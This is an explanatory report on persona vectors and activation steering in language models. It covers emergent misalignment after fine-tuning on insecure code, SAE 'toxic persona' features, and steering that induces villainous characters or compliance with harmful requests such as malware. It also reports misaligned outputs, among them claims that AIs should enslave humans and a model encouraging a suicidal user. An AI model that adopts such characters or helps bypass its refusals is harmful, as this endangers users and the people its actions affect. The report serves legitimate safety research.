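# Using persona directions to induce misaligned characters in language models

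## Characters as directions inside a language model

A persona direction, or persona vector, is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations along which the model's expression of a character or trait varies. Researchers have found such directions for sycophancy, humour and a character they label "evil", and they can subtract a direction while the model runs to suppress the corresponding character or trait. In principle, someone could instead add the direction to try to elicit that character or trait. This requires no retraining, only a copy of the model whose activations they can modify. Whether this possibility should affect what researchers publish and which models companies release depends on how the technique works, what sort of character appears, and what someone intent on misuse could do without it.

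### One character among many

A chat model starts as a base model, a network that a developer trains to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a base model the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with a state governor, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. A second model had also gone through post-training, the later stages in which developers train on example conversations and on judgements of the model's answers. It gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

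To predict text well, a language model has to predict what the people in it will say and do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story about two rival colleagues, which a model can continue only with some representation of what each of them wants. On their account, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character a user talks to. They say they do not know how complete this account is. They also note that the evidence for it may be biased, because representations that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a model acquires later, so researchers would find them disproportionately often.

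### Activations and the difference of averages

At each layer, a language model represents the token it is processing as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so "direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe they took over from them. The model answers a set of questions under two kinds of instruction, one calling for the trait and one calling for its opposite. A second model grades every answer for whether it shows the intended persona and whether it is coherent, and the researchers throw out those that fail on either count. They average the activations over the tokens of each surviving answer, average again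 within each group, and subtract:

v = mean(activations when the trait is shown) − mean(activations when it is not)

The two groups of answers respond to the same questions, so whatever they have in common cancels. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) explain in *SYNC* that what remains is the difference in how the answers express the persona. That is the intention, but if malicious answers also tend to be shorter or ruder than harmless ones, v will include some of that difference too.

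In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to map many characters at once. They studied three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and the researchers computed a vector for every role the model took on successfully. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The largest dimension had bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, and the models' default assistant character was almost at the consultants' end. In ordinary chat, these dimensions explained only about a fifth to a third of the variation in activations; the rest probably reflects what an answer is about and how it is worded. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training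 steers a model towards the assistant's region of the map but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The difference of averages works only for a trait that a researcher has thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way round this. It is a second network, which researchers train to take the model's activations apart into separately interpretable pieces and put them back together. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, writes down the two halves, which with slightly different letters are:

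f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the activation, f is a much longer list of feature values, φ is a simple nonlinear function and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The autoencoder is called sparse because nearly all the entries of f are zero for any one token. In the SAE that Morise trained for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an activation has 4,096 entries and f has 65,536, of which at most 256 can be nonzero at once. Each entry of f has its own column in W_dec, and that column is a direction in activation space. Researchers call these directions SAE features.

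Researchers infer what a feature stands for from the passages of text that activate it most, but this method is fallible. Morise cites findings that easily interpreted features do not necessarily steer a model well, so a label like "toxic" remains a guess until someone adds the feature to a running model and observes the effect.

### Adding and subtracting

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while it runs. At each token, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

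h' = h + αv

where α is a number of the experimenter's choosing, and the later layers carry on from h' as if nothing had happened. Suppose an activation had only two entries, and the averages came to (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then v is (2, 0). An activation of (2, 5) becomes (4, 5) when α is 1 and (0, 5) when α is −1. The entry tied to the trait moves and the other stays where it was.

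A positive α strengthens the trait in the model's answers, and a negative α weakens it. The character that results from a positive α is called the induced character. The model's weights don't change, so removing the extra term restores the original behaviour. Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues in which measured personality scores rose almost linearly with α for nine of ten personality directions. However, Morise found that fluency fell as α grew when steering a model towards particular kinds of question, rather than towards characters. Lambert also notes research suggesting that beyond some point a larger α may reduce the effect.

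Persona directions also seem to form very early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from 17 public pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, even though the earliest pointed only roughly the same way as their final counterparts (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A second model of similar size, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results. If larger models behave the same way, post-training suppresses unwanted characters without removing them, and anyone who has the weights could strengthen them again.

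### Emergent misalignment and the search for misaligned characters

Much of the interest in misaligned characters comes from an unexpected result in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small dataset of 6,000 coding tasks. Each task came with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks it had not seen. But when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology.

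After training on a narrow harmful task, GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of about 20% on a selected set of questions. This rate is the share of answers that a grader judges both misaligned and coherent. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, and the later GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after similar training. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after such narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class on security. The code alone therefore cannot be the explanation, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Marks and colleagues describe this in terms of characters. Training on an answer shifts the model towards the kind of character who would give it, and one who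 secretly plants vulnerabilities in someone else's program is probably unpleasant in other ways too.

If that is right, the unpleasant character should be visible in the activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They ran GPT-4o on the same questions before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked about 2.1 million SAE features by how much their activity increased. They steered with each of the top thousand and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They selected these ten before reading the texts that activated them. The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and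 several others were related to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that the model learns various characters during pre-training, some of them bad, and that narrow training on bad answers amplifies whichever characters make those answers likely, along with their other tendencies. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

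Later work complicates this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves, cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction of matched size left it at 4.4%. But in another experiment in the paper, steering away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. This second result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model with a single training run per condition, and it concerns steering during training, not steering a finished model. Even so, it weakens the view that harmful training simply strengthens the persona direction.

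### Who can steer a model

Steering requires reading h partway through the computation and overwriting it. Finding v also requires reading activations, many times over. *Genesis Steering* (2026) lists white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's activations or weights, as a requirement for activation steering. Customers of a closed model can only send and receive text, so only the developer and anyone it gives white-box access can steer the model. An open-weight model can be steered by anyone with suitable hardware.

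Betley and colleagues were able to fine-tune GPT-4o without working at OpenAI. A second study searched the model's activations for misaligned characters, which only researchers at the company could do.

### The worry as an argument

Research is dual-use when the same knowledge or tool serves both protective and harmful ends. Persona directions do have protective uses. According to Lambert, measuring how far an activation lies along a persona direction can predict, before the model starts writing, how strongly its answer will show the trait, and a related measurement can identify training examples likely to shift a model's character for the worse.

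Papers on steering tend to acknowledge in their ethics statements that the method can be misused. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) says that misuse only requires changing a plus sign to a minus sign. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) adds that steering makes open-weight models easier to misuse because it needs no expensive training, while *TopoSteer* (2026) asks anyone who releases steering vectors to document how others might misuse them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) is more reserved, saying that simple difference-of-averages steering already carries the risk, though stronger control may amplify it. Each statement is only a few sentences long and includes no measurements. *Genesis Steering* does report vectors that work both ways, but they control refusal. The refusal direction, whose presence makes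 a chat model decline a request, is different from a character.

Written out as an argument, the worry has five premises:

1. A direction that suppresses a misaligned character when someone subtracts it will bring that character out when someone adds it.
2. The induced character is harmful, and not merely unpleasant to read.
3. Inducing it gives a misuser something that existing means of misuse do not.
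4. Publishing persona vectors, or the methods for finding them, makes this easier to do.
5. Once a developer has released a model's weights nobody can recall them, so whatever the release makes possible is irreversible.

If all five hold, researchers who publish persona vectors and developers who release weights both contribute to a harm they cannot undo.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Adding a direction might reliably produce a character that sounds vicious but gives a criminal no help. Or the character might be dangerous, but its marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond what is already possible without it) might still be close to zero because a misuser could get the same answers in other ways.

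The premise about publication also depends on the premise about weights. A persona vector is specific to the model it came from, because the entries in another model's activations represent different things. If that model is closed, an outsider who obtains the vector cannot add it to the model's activations. If it is open-weight, anyone who can add a published vector also has the access needed to compute one, and publication saves them some labour and skill.

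## Whether the direction that suppresses a character can also summon it

To find out whether a direction that suppresses a character can also summon it, researchers have to run the model both with the direction subtracted and with it added. The steering formula accepts either sign of α, which suggests that adding the direction should summon the character if subtracting it suppresses the character. But the formula describes only the change to the activation, and what the model then writes depends on how its later layers respond.

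### Subtracting, adding and projecting out

Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (2, 3), and a persona direction is v = (0, 1). The second entry measures how strongly the character is present, and the first represents everything else. Subtracting v gives (2, 2), and adding it gives (2, 4).

A third operation, projecting out, removes exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

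h' = h − (h · v)v

Here v has length 1, and h · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the example, the dot product is 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, so projection subtracts 3v from h and leaves (2, 0).

Now start from h = (2, 0), an activation in which the character is absent.

| Operation | From h = (2, 3) | From h = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract v | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Add v | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |
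| Project v out | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Projection doesn't change the second activation, because there is nothing to remove. Adding three units of v still turns (2, 0) into (2, 3), the activation from the first example, so someone can put the character into an activation that contained none of it. Subtraction, unlike projection, takes away a fixed amount whether or not the activation contains that much. Here it produces −1, a value the model might never reach by itself.

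The two starting points correspond roughly to the two kinds of model in the experiments. A model already misaligned by harmful fine-tuning resembles (2, 3), and researchers can test whether subtracting the direction makes it less misaligned. An ordinary chat model resembles (2, 0). Its misalignment rate is already about 0%, so subtraction cannot visibly lower it, and researchers use it to test addition. Because the two tests run on different models, a direction that passes one may fail the other.

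A model may also have more than one way to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a third entry in the activations could also produce the character. Adding v would still bring the character out, but removing v would not stop a model that relied on the third entry. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for a behaviour it calls derailing, which is not a misaligned character. Adding a direction for derailing was enough to produce it. Projecting the direction out eliminated most of the derailing, but something else caused the rest. The number of derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the test items and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other, while projecting out a random direction left 19 and 23.

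### The original result in GPT-4o

The finding that one direction can both suppress and induce a misaligned character comes largely from a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who narrowed 2.1 million SAE features to ten. The misaligned models in their comparison were copies of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on insecure code and on eight kinds of obviously bad advice, including health, legal and car-maintenance advice.

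The researchers started with the thousand features whose activity had risen most on a set of 44 questions. A feature can become more active without causing misalignment, so they added each one to the original GPT-4o at a single fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tried each of the 40 at a range of strengths and found the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They compared the features at those strengths to choose the final ten.

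The 10% limit matters because a large enough push along almost any direction will make a model's text incoherent, and a grader might judge some of that text to be misaligned. The grader also used a fairly strict definition of misalignment. An answer had to show malicious intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical, so wanting more power was not enough by itself.

The researchers kept to the same 10% limit when they subtracted the ten features from the misaligned copies. They had chosen the features for their ability to induce misalignment, so the selection does not explain why subtracting them reduced it. This is good evidence that a direction which induces a misaligned character can also suppress one. However, the premise depends on the reverse inference, that a direction which suppresses such a character can also induce one, and the researchers could not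 test this with features they had chosen for inducing misalignment.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also measured the direction's effect in a way that does not depend on a grader's opinion of the answers. A language model assigns a probability to each next token in a text, and higher probabilities mean the model is more likely to generate that text. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and ran it on their fine-tuning data. The model assigned higher probabilities to the bad advice in every domain and lower probabilities to almost all of the good advice. Adding the direction therefore does part of what harmful fine-tuning does, without changing any weights.

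Wang and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who used a difference of averages instead of an SAE. They found a single vector that misaligned an ordinary model when added and made several misaligned models behave better when removed, so the two-way effect does not seem specific to SAEs. But GPT-4o is a closed model, and the worry is about models that anyone can download.

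### The same experiment on open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, carried out a similar search on four open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, and another on good answers about medicine, and did the same for law and for security. For each SAE feature i they calculated

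Δ_i = average activity in the misaligned copy − average activity in the aligned copy

Because both copies had trained on the same subject, changes that came merely from reading a lot about medicine should cancel out.

From the 200 features with the largest Δ in each subject, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, including features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). They chose these features before steering with them, whereas the OpenAI researchers had steered first. They added each of the 126 candidates to an aligned model at several strengths, asked the model eight open-ended questions, sampled 30 answers to each question and had another model grade them. For each candidate, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it reached while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

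| Model | Candidates | Candidates that induced misalignment | Highest rate from adding one feature | Highest rate from harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | about 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The last column gives the highest rate among the three subjects. (The paper's own summary has slightly lower fine-tuning figures for Llama and Qwen, 23% and 25%, which would put steering just ahead in Llama.)

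In Gemma 3 27B, adding one direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, against at most 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. At that steering strength, 9.6% of answers were incoherent, which was close to the limit and left little room to steer more strongly. Steering also produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning in Gemma 2, where three separate features passed 30%, but clearly fewer in Qwen.

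### The best feature and the typical feature

Across the four models, 25 of the 126 candidates (about 20%) induced misalignment. That count is generous, since it includes a feature that reached only 4.4% misalignment. Only six candidates exceeded 20% misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, the strongest feature reached 62% and the second strongest 12.5%.

To test whether the choice of features mattered, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features per model drawn at random from the same pool of 200. They report this comparison for the three smaller models. The best rate for each chosen feature averaged 4.6% in Gemma 2, 3.3% in Qwen and 2.2% in Llama, compared with 0.06%, 0.20% and 0.06% for the random features. The gap was about 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.7).

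This rules out the idea that any strong perturbation makes a model malicious. The random features were also drawn from those that became more active during harmful fine-tuning, so a feature can become more active in this way without being able to cause misalignment. There is no matching figure for Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking result. The other candidates in that model are a partial substitute, since none exceeded 12.5%, but they are not a random sample.

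The average of 2% to 5% is what to expect from picking a plausible feature off the list and adding it, which usually has little effect. Getting the maximum of 62% requires trying the whole list and keeping the best feature. The maximum seems more relevant to misuse, because a person who wants a malicious model needs only one direction that works and can make unlimited attempts on a downloaded model.

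Testing features is slow, though the delay is unlikely to stop anyone determined. Vetter and colleagues needed three to five hours to test one feature at one strength on Gemma 3 27B, and 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models. Testing all 29 Gemma 3 candidates at three strengths each would take roughly eleven to eighteen days if the runs went one after another.

How much a feature's activity had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar result for vectors made from contrasting examples. Across 50 behaviours, the distance between the activations for positive and negative examples was not meaningfully related to how strongly the vector changed the model's answers. A direction that clearly separates villainous text from ordinary text may therefore work poorly for inducing a villainous character.

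The maximum is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose both the feature and its strength using the same eight questions they used to report the result. With 240 answers, a feature with a true rate of 12% could not plausibly reach 62% by luck alone, but the rate could be quite different on other questions.

### When inducing and suppressing come apart

Vetter and colleagues then subtracted the 25 successful features from the misaligned copies. The strongest inducers were often not the strongest suppressors, which suggests that flipping the sign does not simply reverse the effect. The four Gemma features below illustrate the mismatch. Each arrow runs from the unsteered misalignment rate to the rate after subtraction.

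| Feature | Rate when added to an aligned model | Subtracted, medical copy | Subtracted, legal copy | Subtracted, security copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% → 5% | 25% → 16% | 27% → 6% |
| Gemma 3: AI and dystopian fiction | 4% | 35% → 4% | 25% → 9% | 27% → 7% |
| Gemma 2: grandiose villainous declarations | 36% | 28% → 0.4% | 17% → 0.4% | 19% → 0.8% |
| Gemma 2: moralising about gender | 35% | 28% → 12% | 17% → 15% | 19% → 10% |

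The weakest inducer in Gemma 3 was among its best suppressors, and on the legal copy it worked considerably better than the feature that had reached 62% as an inducer. The two Gemma 2 features were almost equally good at inducing misalignment, but subtracting one nearly eliminated it, while subtracting the other barely helped the legal copy. Subtracting Qwen's strongest inducer lowered the rate in its legal copy only from 21% to 18%, while subtracting a feature for exaggerated sarcastic praise, which had reached just 10% as an inducer, lowered it to 5%. Subtracting some features did not help. With one Gemma 3 feature related to infidelity, the legal copy ended at 31%, above its starting point of 25%.

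Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a feature works best when the feature induces misalignment through the same mechanism that causes it in the misaligned model. In the imaginary third entry, the gender feature can make a healthy model misbehave, but the copy trained on bad legal advice seems to misbehave mostly through a different mechanism, so subtracting the feature leaves the main cause in place.

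*BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides some evidence that there are several routes to misalignment. Its method penalises chosen SAE features during harmful fine-tuning to stop the training from using them. This suppressed emergent misalignment over one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training. The evidence suggests that other features, or directions the SAE had not captured, took over the same role. The paper found less support for two other explanations, that the penalised features had changed their meaning or that later layers had bypassed the block.

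In other cases the same direction is much better at inducing misalignment than at suppressing it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in a synthetic setting where every task can be answered in an aligned or a misaligned way. Adding the misalignment direction to an aligned model reduced its aligned answers from 96% to 23%, while subtracting it from a misaligned model raised them only from 55% to 64%. Both effects were weaker with a broader range of tasks, where adding the direction reduced aligned answers from 76% to 54% and subtracting it raised them from 38% to 44%. Such a direction would help an attacker more than a defender if these results held for chat models, but they may not, because the tasks are artificial and involve no characters.

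### Suppressing a villain by adding something else

So far the suppressing direction has always been a misaligned one with its sign reversed, but researchers can also try restoring features that harmful fine-tuning made less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a search through the thousand features at the bottom of the ranking, whose activity had fallen while the toxic persona's rose. Adding several of them back re-aligned the misaligned models.

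Vetter and colleagues found the same in open-weight models. Adding a feature related to the assistant describing its role reduced misalignment in Llama's medical copy from 23% to 1.7%. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment in Gemma 2's medical copy from 28% to 1.3%. These results are as good as the best from subtracting a villain.

A less closely related direction can also reduce misalignment, though by less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that reached a misalignment rate of 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original, aligned model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one steering method and 20.8% with another.

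For directions like these, flipping the sign means subtracting honesty or politeness. That might well make a model worse, but there is no strong reason to expect a malicious character to appear. A model that is less like the assistant could take on many other characters, and Lu and colleagues found bards and ghosts at the far end of the Assistant Axis. The premise is therefore plausible for a direction that represents a misaligned character, but much less plausible as a claim about every direction that suppresses one.

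### What limits the push

Even with a suitable direction, stronger steering increases misalignment only up to a point. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering alone can cause emergent misalignment, but that in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, moderate steering caused the most. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. The misalignment rate then drops because graders count only coherent answers, and the paper warns against mistaking this for a return to safe behaviour.

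Steering towards a harmful persona also tends to damage a model's coherence sooner than steering away from it. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards and away from six personas, including an evil one, a sycophantic one and a chronically helpless one. Strong enough steering reduced coherence in both directions, but coherence collapsed at smaller strengths, and more steeply, when they added the persona. They suggest that subtracting a persona moves the model towards the neutral answers it usually gives, while adding one moves it into states it is rarely in.

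Someone checking the model with a standard test could miss this loss of coherence. Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed within half a percentage point of normal for every persona except the one that makes things up, even at steering strengths that made the model's ordinary prose incoherent. Izawa and colleagues also found that a more narrowly targeted intervention produces the persona while losing less coherence, so the limit may be due more to today's usual steering method than to anything permanent.

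Some traits do not respond to addition in the first place. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits by two numbers, the score for a trait without steering (from 0 to 100) and the average change at the strongest steering tested:

Δ = average over layers of (score with steering − score without steering)

A trait is "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is "steerable" if the model barely shows it until someone adds the direction. The remaining traits are "intractable", for instance because the model refuses to write the examples needed to build the vector or because the vector has no measurable effect. For some traits, adding the direction even made the trait weaker, giving a negative Δ. Such refusals are an obstacle to the difference-of-averages recipe in particular, since the SAE searches found their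 directions without asking the model to play a villain.

### How far flipping the sign works

A vector can be trained to promote a persona when added to a model's activations and suppress it when subtracted. Wicaksana and colleagues describe a method that trains only the vector, v, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each batch of examples, the method randomly sets a sign d to +1 or −1 and adds dv to the activations. When d is +1, training rewards the vector for making answers that show the persona more likely. When d is −1, it rewards the opposite. A difference of averages or an SAE feature isn't trained this way, so any symmetry it shows is a finding about the model.

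Common ways of scoring vectors can hide a difference between how well a vector suppresses a trait and how well it induces it. Wicaksana and colleagues measure steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to a model's trait scores at negative, zero and positive strengths. A vector that gives scores of 0, 50 and 60 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 would have a slope of 30, and so would one that gives 40, 50 and 100. But the first suppresses the trait strongly and induces it weakly, while the second does the reverse. Judging whether a vector built for safety is also dangerous would require separate results for negative and positive strengths.

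The first premise is unreliable if it means that a given suppressing direction will also induce a misaligned character. Some of the best suppressors induced one only weakly, and others do not represent a misaligned character at all. A weaker version is that someone who can steer an open-weight model can often find some direction that brings out a misaligned character. This has good support in models of up to 27 billion parameters, although the strength of the effect varies a great deal between models. The worry about open weights depends only on the weaker version, because a misuser can search for an inducing direction without starting from a suppressing one. The stronger version matters to a researcher deciding whether to publish a particular vector, who has to test that vector with a positive sign to find out whether it holds.

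## What kind of character the added direction produces

Vetter and colleagues found that a grader judged up to 62% of a steered model's answers both misaligned and coherent. The grader can give that verdict to an answer that gloats about the end of humanity or to one that calmly recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Persona directions are a concern only if the character they induce is harmful, and not merely unpleasant to read, so this section distinguishes four things that adding a direction might produce.

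| Outcome | Response to an ordinary question | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Theatrical villain | Threats, gloating, talk of domination | More of the same, with little that anyone could use |
| A character that is merely not the assistant | Depends on the character | Depends on the character |
| A compliant model | A normal answer | Carries out the request |
| A model that volunteers or pursues harm | Bad advice or sabotage that nobody asked for | May help, or may harm the person asking |

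One model can show several of these at once, but they endanger different people. Someone who wants help with a crime needs a compliant model and gains little from one that talks like a villain. A model that does harm without being asked mainly endangers users who don't know that someone has steered it, and anyone its actions can affect when it acts by itself. It may also be poor at helping with crimes, since it could give its own operator bad advice.

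### Villains on the page

Moskvoretskii and colleagues print examples of text generated with their evil vector. One prompt introduced a person who notices a flaw in a system. In the steered model's continuation, he could not resist using the flaw to wreak havoc on the world, and absolute power was one button press away. A grader gave this passage 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence. In another example, a man who had been hurt by someone became a remorseless psychopath who tortures people for fun. That passage scored 95 for evil and 89 for coherence.

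Moskvoretskii and colleagues take such samples as evidence that steering reliably produces an evil persona. The passages are villainous, but they contain nothing a reader could use, not even a description of the flaw. The prompts were also story openings. The direction turned the characters into villains, but this doesn't show that a steered chat model would treat its user badly.

The usual method for extracting persona vectors may make this kind of result more likely, because its examples come from a model told to act evil. Such a model probably exaggerates, and the grader that selects the answers may miss advice that is harmful in subtle, technical ways.

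### Leaving the assistant behind

Steering can also move a model away from its usual character without giving it a malicious one. Lu and colleagues studied this with a direction they call the Assistant Axis. They averaged the activations of a model answering as its default self, then subtracted the average of the vectors for the roles it had fully taken on:

a = mean(activations as the assistant) − mean(role vectors)

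Adding the direction a steers the model towards the assistant, and subtracting it steers the model away. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model usually accepts such a role while still describing itself as an AI. The researchers steered the model away from the assistant and asked it, in each role, about its name and origins. A second model judged who seemed to be answering.

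All three models became more likely to claim to be someone else. In the role of an economist, Qwen 3 32B claimed to come from São Paulo, and as a debugger it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama 3.3 70B changed identity most readily and split evenly between human and nonhuman characters, while Gemma 2 27B more often took on nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Qwen's debugger turned into an entity called C-17 that prayed to a god of code. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

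These characters are strange but not malicious. Lu and colleagues also tested for harm directly, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers considerably, mostly because the models answered a harmless version of the question, not because they refused more often. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful answers only slightly. Because the models were already playing a harmful role, this test doesn't show how often steering away would produce harmful answers without such an instruction.

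In a separate experiment, Qwen played one of the 275 roles and answered an innocuous question, then received a harmful one. The further its first answer lay from the assistant, the more often it complied with the harmful question, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Answers near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harmful ones. But the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, and the demon complied more often. Moving a model away from its default character therefore makes bad characters possible, but whether it adopts one depends on something else as well.

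Models can also leave the assistant character in ordinary use. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this in long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they identified themselves and in their register. A tired-sounding or oddly named coding assistant is a product fault, but hardly the kind of harm people fear from misaligned characters.

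### Capping activations along the axis

The same axis gives researchers a way to keep a model in character. Lu and colleagues call it activation capping, though in this use it sets a floor. At each token they measure how far the activation h lies along the axis and, if it falls below a threshold τ, raise it to the threshold:

h' = h − a · min(h · a − τ, 0)

Here a has length 1. Suppose τ is 2. If h · a is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5a, which raises h · a to 2. If h · a is 3, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does not change activations already within the assistant's range.

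Capping with a threshold near the assistant's typical position cut harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama at the best settings tested. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop overall. The remaining harmful answers may come from something the axis doesn't measure, since a model can presumably stay close to the assistant's usual manner and still answer a request it should refuse.

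Capping also helped when users weren't trying to make the model misbehave. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted when a user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their awareness. One distressed user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model encouraged them. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

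These results come from three open-weight models without reasoning training, and the users were simulated. A company can use capping to protect the people who talk to its model, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

### Complying with harmful requests

The clearest evidence that an added direction can make a model more useful for harm comes from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, by Cao and colleagues. They did not ask a model to play a villain. They fine-tuned a copy of it on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same coding requests, and averaged the difference:

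v = mean(activations of the fine-tuned copy − activations of the original)

Models with and without v added were then tested on two standard collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). The original Qwen3.5 27B gave no harmful answers to either collection. With v added, it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request, including malware, disinformation and economic harm. Five other open-weight models also became more compliant. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that drew a coherent and harmful answer.

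| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with v added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 29% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.3% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4% | 33% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 8% | 34% |

In every model, steering produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning from which the direction was derived, and it did so on StrongREJECT too. The steered models' answers may also be easier to use, because they less often included the irrelevant programming that models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to add to their replies. Cao and colleagues also give examples of the steered model answering a request that the fine-tuned copy refused, though these individual examples don't show how often this happens.

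In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, stronger steering again worked only up to a point. The share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT prompts peaked at 37% and fell to 0% at the strongest setting, where only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent.

A direction made the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers, and almost every reply was coherent. This suggests that the content of the insecure training matters. The control isn't perfect, because Cao and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to the same length, and a shorter one would have pushed the model less. The copy fine-tuned on secure code complied with 10% of StrongREJECT requests and 15% of HEx-PHI requests, so even harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals somewhat.

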